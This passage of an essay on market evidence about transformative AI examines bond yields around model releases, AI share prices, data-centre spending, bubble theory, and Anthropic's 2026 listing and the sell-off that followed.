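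Chow and colleagues used a more detailed model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year, and a 15% chance of causing extinction if it does. In this model, a 10% chance of arrival by 2043 raised the 30-year yield by 0.5 percentage points, a 20% chance raised it by 1.1 points and a 45% chance by about 3 points. A 50% chance by 2032 raised it by 6.5 points. These effects are larger than those in the table because AI can still arrive after the stated date. For example, if AI has a 50% chance of arriving in each decade if it hasn't already arrived, the chance of thirty years without it is only one in eight.

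### Where yields are and what else moves them

The American government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real interest rates almost directly. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. By their rough estimate, a 3-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of American government bonds by about $1 trillion, so a trader who foresaw it could make a lot of money, subject to the limits to arbitrage.

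*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the 30-year yield had risen to 2.7% by May 2026. If expectations of AI explained the whole 1.1-point rise, the approximation above would put the chance of a boom at about 28%. But nobody knows what the yield would have been without AI, and an error of half a point in that baseline would change the estimated chance from zero to 14%.

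Yields can also move much further than that for ordinary reasons. They rose by 2 percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks raising rates. Over longer periods, ageing populations and longer retirements affect how much people save. Investors also want compensation for the risk that rates will change during a long loan, and for holding TIPS, which are harder to trade than ordinary government bonds. Borrowing to build data centres could push rates up too, even if the AI they run never became transformative.

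Growth and interest rates are linked in the data, but only loosely. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real yield about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds. Expected growth accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in those yields, and for no more than a tenth of the variation in how much they changed.

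Chow and colleagues also describe cases where the theory fails. People might mainly care how their consumption compares with their neighbours', in which case a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would give them no reason to save less. AI might also create things that money can't buy today. If it produced a treatment for ageing, even very rich people might want as much money as they could get, so it would make sense to save for it. In both cases a boom would not change interest rates, although expected extinction would still raise them.

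In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### Bond yields around model releases

Because many things affect the level of yields, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how yields change when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Other news also moves yields on those dates, but its effects should roughly average out over many releases, unless it tends to arrive at the same time as new models.

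Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities. The fall lasted about six weeks and mostly began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers often see models early.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests. In the first, they drew random dates within each calendar year 5,000 times and counted how often the changes around those dates were as large as the changes around the real releases. In the second, they kept the real release dates but shifted the series of bond yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, but it needs later data, so they left out releases after early July 2025.

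They also split the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which suggests faster progress than people had expected. It moved later around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values, adjusted for the number of different bonds tested. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one found if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions hold.

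| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

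The evidence that yields fell is fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one, and almost all of it comes from releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when forecasters brought their forecast dates forward by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. Over the longer window, this relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

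Thirty dates is still a small sample, and 16 of them fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. One date, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which gave investors a reason unrelated to GPT-4 to buy safe bonds. Leaving out any single date barely changes the results, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes them statistically insignificant.

It is also strange that yields didn't rise when progress disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the disappointing releases weren't really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

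Björkegren (2026) raises a more serious complication in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which builds on an earlier version of the study. Nearly all the models in that version were closed, meaning only the company and its partners can run them. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release but rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect.

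Open and closed models use similar technology, so this result is hard to explain if traders respond only to AI's growing capabilities. They may be reacting to who will profit from it. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, the split that mattered most in the later study. He warns that the data are limited, and in some tests he couldn't clearly separate the rise in yields around open releases from their general trend.

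### What a fall in yields could mean

In theory, yields should have risen if new models made traders expect transformative AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew the obvious conclusion in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which answers "No" and then quotes the abstract of the study's earlier version. Andrews and Farboodi, however, think investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI news seems to move the price of bonds that have no direct connection to AI.

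Under the standard theory, though, the effect is implausibly large. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors must have put the chance at 2.93% a year or more before ChatGPT came out. A chance that high would have added nearly 3 points to long-term real yields, which were only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Without that chance, yields would have been about −1.3%.

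Andrews and Farboodi can also rule out extreme outcomes as the full explanation. An ordinary government bond and a TIPS that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction should affect their prices equally. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS around releases, so something else also changed, possibly expected inflation.

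Several economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's version, AI could make people who own AI shares richer while reducing the wages of people who don't. Those who expect lower wages would save more, and if they buy most of the safe bonds, yields would fall even as the economy grew faster.

The formula above shows how this could hide a boom. Suppose there is still a 20% chance of 30% growth, but also a 20% chance that AI leaves bond buyers with half the consumption they would normally have after thirty years. With γ at 1, money in that poorer future is worth twice as much to them as it normally would be. The yield is then 3.0%, the same as it would be without AI.

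Maresca's own model produces a much bigger effect. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If he is right, low yields are hardly evidence against transformative AI. But in his earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rose substantially before the technology arrived, because each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth at the time of arrival.

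Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it mattered less. Rich people's choices carry more weight in markets, so if a small group expects enormous wealth, its wish to spend now should still push rates up. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Given these objections, Maresca's argument holds only if the people who set bond prices are not those who expect to get rich from AI.

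Ricardo Caballero also explains falling yields through the saving of rich households, but in his account nobody has to become poorer. Wealthy people save a larger share of their money than others do. If AI raises the value of what they own, they have more to save, and yields fall because some of that saving goes into safe bonds.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think American government bonds become safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax and make the debt easier to repay. Lenders would then accept a lower rate. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, combines this idea with extra saving by worried households, and argues that AI may lower real rates for some years even if it raises growth in the long run. However, if lenders had become less worried about default, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the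 releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost.

Uncertainty alone could also keep yields from rising much. In a model by Wachter and Wachter, AI eventually dominates the economy and keeps producing occasional large jumps in productivity. With γ at 3, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people save less when they expect to be richer but save more when they are less sure how much richer they will be.

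A forecaster can therefore learn a little from bond yields. Yields of 2.7% are hard to explain if investors are nearly certain of a shared boom or of extinction in the next few decades. They are compatible with investors seeing a chance below 50% of either, and a larger chance of a boom that benefits only some people.

### Share prices

AI share prices are harder to interpret than government bond prices, though they seem a more natural place to look for beliefs about AI. A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect and on how they value money in the futures where those profits arrive. A government bond's payments are nearly fixed, so its price depends mainly on how investors value money in the future.

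Even faster growth doesn't necessarily make shares more valuable. Suppose dividends, the payments companies make to shareholders, grow at the same steady rate g as the whole economy. The price of the market as a multiple of its dividends is then

P/D = 1/(r − g)

Putting in the Ramsey rule for r gives

P/D = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

If γ is 1, growth drops out of the equation, because investors expect higher dividends but also discount them at a higher rate, and the two effects cancel. With γ at 2 and ρ at 1%, raising growth from 2% to 4% cuts the multiple from 33 to 20. One estimate that Chow and colleagues cite, based on mortgage choices, corresponds to a γ of 10, in which case news of faster growth would lower share prices sharply. Economists who study asset prices usually assume a γ below 1, in which case the same news would raise share prices.

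Chow and colleagues point to other problems with inferring expectations about transformative AI from a single AI company's share price. Extinction would make the shares worthless. Even if the technology worked safely, the company might have promised to give away profits above a certain level, or a government might take it over. The leading AI company might also be privately held, like OpenAI.

People may also buy AI shares as insurance. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) looks at the possibility that an AI takeoff would be a disaster for most investors. Shares that did well in that disaster would be worth holding even at a high price.

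For example, a worker might see a 10% chance that AI will halve what she can afford to spend. An AI share that pays $10 if that happens and nothing otherwise has an average payoff of $1. But if γ is 1, each dollar would be worth twice as much to her after the loss, so she would pay up to $2 for her first share (ignoring any discount for the wait). Anyone who took that price as a forecast would infer a 20% chance. If γ were 2, she would pay up to $4, and the apparent chance would be 40%. A high price for an AI share might therefore reflect fear of AI as well as optimism about its profits.

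Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the chip maker Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Traders may have already guessed how good the models would be, or higher expected profits and changes in discount rates may have offset each other. We can't tell from share prices alone which of these happened.

Wachter and Wachter estimate a growth forecast from the S&P 500. They take the 2.7% real yield, add 5 percentage points for the extra return that investors want for holding risky shares, and round the total up to 8%. Subtracting the index's dividend yield, which was 1.06% in May 2026, leaves expected dividend growth of about 7% a year. But the 5 points are an assumption. If investors wanted only 3, the same share prices would imply growth of about 4.6%.

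### What companies spend

Technology companies spend their own money on data centres, and their managers see sales figures and test results that outsiders don't. Wachter and Wachter use the companies' spending to estimate what the managers must believe. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $155 billion in 2022 and about $380 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027.

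The calculation begins with the equipment that the companies had before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that such equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out. The companies must then have had equipment worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to how productive it is. If productivity multiplies by B, the companies want B times as much equipment, and have to replace more of it each year. Their total spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 would be

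620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 0.75B)

Actual and forecast spending for those years totals $2,452 billion, which gives a B of about 2.7. If the managers expected a smaller rise in productivity, they would expect the investments to lose money.

About three-quarters of that $2,452 billion comes from the figures for 2026 and 2027, and none of the companies had given formal guidance for 2027. However, the result doesn't depend heavily on the 2027 figure. B would be about 2.4 if spending in 2027 matched 2026, and about 2.0 if it fell to the 2025 level.

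The 2.7-fold rise applies only to the AI sector, which in the model was about 3% of the economy before the boom. By 2030 the rise adds about 5% to the size of the economy, or 0.8% a year. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, but far less than growth of 30% a year.

The much higher growth figures in the paper come from Wachter and Wachter's further assumption that another 2.7-fold jump has a 50% chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030.

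| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% |

They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, but nothing in the spending data shows that managers think another jump is that likely. The companies' spending therefore supports the 5% figure, if the model is right, but gives little reason to prefer 58% to 20%. Even the singularity scenario averages only 8.3% extra growth a year.

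### Are the managers right?

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method shows what managers believe about productivity, and that managers could be wrong, as when companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case the true rise in productivity would be larger than 2.7-fold.

Competition can cause overspending even when no single company's plan looks foolish. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market, together they build twice what customers need. If demand justified only half of the $2,452 billion, as in this example, the same formula gives a productivity rise of about 1.6-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

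To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. So each company seems to expect a great deal, even when considered on its own. But at most one of them can be the only survivor, and the calculation doesn't show how much of their combined spending will pay off.

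Managers also don't need to be confident of another productivity jump to invest more. In the model, a 50% chance of one the following year raises the amount of equipment worth owning from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If some of today's spending is a bet on a future jump, the productivity gain that managers think they already have is smaller than 2.7-fold. A company that could lose its search or cloud business to a rival's AI has a reason to invest at even lower odds, as does a fund manager who fears missing the winner.

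These companies' judgements are also not independent of AI investors' judgements. The estimate for Amazon's 2027 spending is based partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use huge amounts of its computing power, and both have relied on investors to fund their growth. If those investors are too optimistic, Amazon's order book will be inflated too, and treating venture investment and data centres as separate signs of confidence in AI would count some of the same optimism twice.

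The spending is still good evidence that well-informed managers expect to sell much more AI within a few years. That expectation is mostly about revenue, and systems that can't learn continually might fulfil it.

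## Can markets stay wrong, and is AI in a bubble?

Managers and the investors who fund them can make the same mistake, and traders who notice it may be unable to profit from correcting it. A high price is therefore stronger evidence about AI when people who disagree with it can easily bet against it.

### How a wrong price survives

A trader who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and buying it back later to return it. Suppose the share trades at $100 but is worth only $50. The trader hopes to make $50 and can't make more than $100. If the price goes to $200 before it falls, the trader is down $100 and the broker wants more collateral. The possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

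Most professional traders also use other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that clients judge managers by recent results, so they withdraw their money when a wrong price gets worse, which is when betting against it would pay best. Managers who foresee this make smaller bets to begin with.

Private shares are harder still to bet against, because hardly anyone will lend them. When pessimists have to stay out, optimists set the price, as Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Suppose a company has 20 shares and 100 investors can each afford one. Their estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between $50 and $150. The 20 most optimistic investors buy all the shares at about $130, although the average estimate is $100. If the estimates ranged from $0 to $200, the price would be about $160, so more disagreement raises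 the price even when the average estimate stays the same. But if 20 pessimists could each borrow a share and sell it, the 40 most optimistic investors would each hold one, and the price would drop from about $130 to about $110.

Even optimists may pay more than they think a share is worth if they expect to resell it. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) shows how. For example, two large groups of investors might both value a share at $100 today and agree that next year's results are equally likely to be good or bad. The excitable group would value the share at $140 after good results and $60 after bad ones, and the calm group at $120 or $80. The owner could sell to the excitable group for $140 if the results are good, or to the calm group for $80 if they are bad. Ignoring interest, that makes the share worth $110 to everyone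 today, which is $10 more than anyone would pay if they had to keep it forever.

### Palm, 3Com and the hedge funds

Fama's joint-hypothesis problem makes most mispricings hard to prove, but *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes one that can be shown with almost no theory of the right price. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer business. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. So a 3Com share had to be worth more than 1.525 Palm shares, because it also included a stake in the rest of 3Com.

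Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it cost $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion, even though it had cash in the bank.

The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and short Palm, but there were very few Palm shares to borrow. Traders could construct the equivalent of a Palm share from options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price, for nearly 30% less than an actual share cost. People still bought the actual shares. The mispricing disappeared before 3Com distributed its Palm shares in July, but it had lasted for weeks in a public market, even though anyone could check it by multiplication.

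Palm was an unusual case because the mistake was so easy to demonstrate. No similar sum can show whether an AI laboratory is overpriced.

Informed traders don't always want to correct a price either. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), by Brunnermeier and Nagel, examined the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. The managers held a lot of technology shares while prices were rising, and often sold particular shares before they fell. The filings leave out short positions, so some funds might have been betting against the sector too, but the funds' overall returns rose and fell with technology shares.

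Brunnermeier and Nagel infer that many managers knew prices were too high and chose to profit from the boom while it lasted. Their good timing could have other explanations, such as a habit of selling shares that have stopped rising. Either way, the funds weren't pushing prices down. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management, a famous manager who avoided technology shares, lost clients and closed his funds in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked.

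Mathers argues that investors wouldn't keep paying for something that obviously can't work. This argument is weaker if buyers expect to resell, because they then need to believe only that other people will go on believing the technology works. The argument is stronger for a company that builds data centres for its own use, because it plans to make money from customers rather than from a later buyer.

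### A rise and fall without a mistake

Prices can also soar and collapse when nobody has been foolish. The formula for share prices, 1/(r − g) times the dividend, shows how.

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 per share next year, the dividend will grow by 5% a year, and investors want a 10% return. Each share is worth $20. Now suppose investors think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The share would be worth $12.50 or $50, which averages $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but uncertainty has raised the price by more than half. Pástor and Veronesi (2006) used this effect in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to argue that prices at the time could have been reasonable.

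Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), explains why the price may then fall even though the technology works. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread the risk. Once the whole economy relies on it, a failure would hurt everyone at once, so investors want a higher return for the risk. If they learn that g is 8% but now want a 12% return, the share is worth $25, a fifth less than before.

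Such a case would look like a bubble in hindsight, because the technology succeeded and the price fell. Nobody could have made money by predicting the fall, since it was equally possible beforehand that the technology would stay small.

This theory fits AI, where uncertainty about growth is enormous, but it can be used to justify almost any price. If g is equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth about $105, more than five times its value without the uncertainty. Uncertainty about hand-held computers also can't justify pricing one Palm share above a package containing one and a half of them.

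### How often do sharp rises end in a crash?

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested Fama's doubts about bubbles. They searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had gained at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such rises, of which 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of 40% or more at some point in the next two years. In foreign markets from 1985 to 2014, 53 of 107 similar rises were followed by a crash.

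The chance of a crash rose from about 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150.

Even so, Fama was right that average returns were not unusually low after sharp rises. The two results are compatible. If half of these industries lost 40% and the other half gained 70%, the average return would still be 15%. The industries that crashed also rose about another 30% on average before they peaked, so a short-seller who spotted the danger could still have gone broke.

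Forty cases is a small sample, and several come from the same boom. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the American crash rate would run from about 37% to 68%. A forecaster can reasonably put the odds of a crash after such a rise at about even, but the data don't show whether the industry's products kept improving.

Greenwood and colleagues found that volatility, heavy trading and large sales of new shares all made a crash more likely. AI had plenty of each in the autumn of 2026. In October, Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares (The Business Times, *AI giants' funding ambitions test Wall Street's appetite for risk*, 2026). When Anthropic listed in November, traders exchanged $86 billion of its shares on the first day, more than the $81 billion offering (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*,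 2026). Trading that fast suggests that many buyers did not plan to hold the shares for ten years.

### Testing for an AI bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose combining several methods to find out whether AI is in a bubble:

- Valuation compares a price P with an estimate F of what future profits are worth, and calls ln P − ln F "residual exuberance". It depends heavily on F, and small changes in assumed profit margins can change F a great deal.
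- Explosive-root tests check whether a price's growth speeds up as the price gets higher. But profits can grow that way too, especially in a young industry.
- Log-periodic power law models look for a price that rises ever faster, with quickening wobbles, towards a critical date. They can give false alarms, and their results are often unstable.
- Measures of hype track news coverage, social media and new share sales. Heavy coverage may simply mean there is a lot of news.
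- Payback tests ask whether revenue covers running costs, wear and tear, and a normal return on the money invested.

The payback test is the easiest to apply. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, lasts five years, costs $10 billion a year to run and must earn 10% a year on the money invested. It needs $40 billion a year in revenue (20 + 10 + 10). If its chips are obsolete after three years, it needs about $53 billion.

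Wang and Chen didn't run the methods, so it isn't known whether the results would agree. Their paper sets out data and equations for a future study and reports no new estimates. They judged from other people's evidence that AI is a real revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They thought the risk was greatest in private AI laboratories, speculative data-centre projects and software companies with thin profits, and smaller among profitable chip makers.

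Prices have since moved almost the other way. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic reached a new high. This is a reason not to rely on Wang and Chen's ranking, though it doesn't refute them, since a share can fall without having been overpriced.

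Simple valuation ratios look reassuring. In December 2025 the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 cost 26 times expected profits, compared with more than 80 times at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street sees AI bubble coming*. By 1 December 2026 the broader S&P 500 cost about 17 times expected profits, its lowest ratio since 2023.

However, a low ratio is only as reliable as the profit forecast behind it. Kiplinger (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. Much of that revenue is other technology companies' capital expenditure, so Nvidia's profits would shrink if those customers cut their spending. If profits were half the forecast, a share priced at 17 times expected profits would turn out to have been priced at 34 times actual profits.

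### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing on 19 November let the public trade shares in a major AI laboratory for the first time, and let sceptics bet against them. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) says the company sold 956 million shares at $83 and its founders sold more than 23 million, which comes to about $81.3 billion. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) explains that the underwriters also had an option on up to 147 million more shares, which is why some reports say the offering raised $93.5 billion.

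Reports of Anthropic's total value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion according to The Irish Times and $1.75 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. At that price, the two valuations imply about 13.4 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that staff have a right to but don't yet own, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* says the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price counts options and restricted shares. Without them, the offer valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion.

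Mixing the two counts can make the company's value appear to fall when it has risen. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the value at $1.63 trillion when the shares hit $122.18 on 3 December. That is less than Mint's figure for the first day, although the share price had risen by a quarter.

Anthropic's losses are even easier to misread, because most of them reflect investors' growing enthusiasm for the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's amended filing shows revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that their holders can convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might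 have to hand over, and accountants record that increase as a loss.

The operating loss, which leaves those changes out, was $1.3 billion over the nine months. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Depending on the measure, its result for the first half of the year was a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of about $0.7 billion or, on the adjusted measure that WGCU quotes, an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

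A rough calculation shows what a buyer at the offer price needed to believe. Suppose the buyer wants a return of 10% a year for five years. The company's value must then rise from $1.5 trillion to about $2.4 trillion. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, the company needs a profit of about $97 billion. At a 30% profit margin, it needs revenue of about $320 billion a year, about four times the $81 billion annual rate of October 2026. At a 10% margin, it needs about $970 billion.

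Fourfold growth in five years isn't absurd for a company whose revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. The profit margin is harder to defend. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the nine months, more than half of its revenue, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion more over many years. Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to generate cash over a full year until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. So the price is open to dispute, but mostly over competition and costs, and two people who agreed completely about what Claude can do could still disagree about it.

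The small number of shares on sale may also have mattered, as Miller's theory would predict. A News calculates that the offering covered about 5.8% of the company, close to the fraction of Palm that 3Com sold. About half of the institutions that asked for shares got none. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and funds that copy the index will have to own its shares regardless of anyone's opinion about AI. JPMorgan expects these funds to buy more than $12 billion of the shares, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de.

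### Circular financing

Several of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing power or chips. Amazon owns nearly 15% of its shares and Google about 13%, and Nvidia bought shares in the private sale. Critics call this *circular financing*, because money that a supplier invests in an AI company can come back to the supplier as sales.

Circular financing makes an investment weaker evidence of what the investor believes. An outside investor who wants an expected return of 1.5 times the money, and thinks the shares will either triple or become worthless, needs the chance of success to be at least 50%. If a chip maker invests $10 billion and the laboratory spends it all on chips from that chip maker, which cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker has only $3 billion at risk. To get the same 1.5 times return, it needs an expected $4.5 billion. It would get $30 billion on success, so it needs the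 chance of success to be only 15%.

This calculation assumes that the chip maker couldn't have sold the chips to anyone else. During a shortage it could have, so the investment costs the full $10 billion and the break-even probability goes back to 50%. Circular deals are therefore most misleading when demand is weak, which is also when suppliers have the most reason to make them.

Circular financing is small compared with Anthropic's spending commitments. The whole $26 billion private sale would cover about 3% of them. Customers have to pay for most of the rest, and more than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September. But if AI revenue disappoints, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

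### The sell-off of November 2026

Technology shares had been falling since early October, and on 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading, they plunged. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives that day's closing figures. The rest of the table draws on CNA, the two Business Times and Irish Times reports already mentioned, and The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026).

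| Date | Anthropic shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) | |
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | Nasdaq 100 down just over 2% |
| 20 November | About $89 | Nasdaq Composite down 5.3%, S&P 500 down 3.7%, Nvidia down 14% |
| 24 November | $81.90 at the close | |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest point | Nasdaq 100 briefly 20% below its record |
| 1 December | $110.76 | Nvidia about 34% below its record |
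| 3 December | $122.18 at the highest point | |

Investors had many reasons to sell. Xinhua links Nvidia's fall on 20 November to reports that American regulators were examining its accounts, and says traders considered a December interest-rate rise almost certain. Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* reports that analysts and investors worried about who would pay for data centres, all the more because Nvidia helps to finance other AI companies and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections also made tighter regulation of AI more likely.

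Nobody knows how much each of these contributed. Nvidia's shares soared on 23 November after the company reinstated Huang, then fell by as much as 9% two days later. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG called Huang's return "a sideshow" in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) and blamed higher interest rates and how companies were financing AI. But government bond yields fell on both 20 and 25 November, as investors looked for somewhere safe. Rising yields may have weakened AI shares over the autumn, but they can't explain the drop on those two days.

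None of these explanations involves a discovery about what AI systems can do, so the likelihood ratio for a capability claim is close to 1. Suppose a month of news this bad would produce a fall this large 30% of the time if AI's technical prospects were unchanged, and 35% of the time if they had quietly worsened. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should raise their probability that prospects had worsened from 50% to about 54%.

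The rebound is another reason for caution. Anthropic's shares rose 65% from their low on 25 November to their high on 3 December. A forecaster who treated the fall as good evidence that AI was reaching its limits would have had to treat the rise as good evidence that it wasn't, and so would have changed their mind twice in two weeks. Anyone who shorted the shares at the low could still turn out to be right about Anthropic, but by the high they would have lost almost two-thirds of the amount they had bet.

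The news on the evening of 3 December was more directly about AI. *Anthropic Aktie* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter. The Journal blamed a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. The Nasdaq fell by about 2% the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

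That is direct evidence for a revenue claim about OpenAI. It may also be slight evidence about capability, because customers who see little improvement in a model have less reason to pay for it. But customers may have preferred a rival's model. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone.

### What a crash would bear on

A crash is most relevant to claims about price, since investors who paid the old price have lost money. But it doesn't prove that the old price was unreasonable, because interest rates may have changed or the new price may be wrong. For example, anyone who sold Anthropic at $73.85 would have had to pay more to buy it back a week later.

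A fall in an AI company's share price bears on claims about revenue if disappointing sales caused it. Forecasters should lower their estimates of AI revenue when Nvidia's share price falls because a large customer has cancelled orders, but they have much less reason to when the cause is its chief executive's departure.

Timing claims are different because a crash can delay new abilities. Companies that can't raise money will build fewer data centres and train fewer models. Smaller companies with heavy debts would be affected first. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was already facing much higher borrowing costs in October. The largest companies could cancel all the growth planned for 2027, spend the same as in 2026, and still be spending about twice as much as in 2025. If a crash cut spending no further than that, it would justify moving a forecast date back somewhat, but not by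 decades.

A crash has almost no bearing on claims about AI capabilities. If fergusq is right that current algorithms can't learn continually, that was true both when Anthropic's shares cost $122 and when they cost $74, and the way to find out is to test the systems.

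## Who was right in earlier technology booms?

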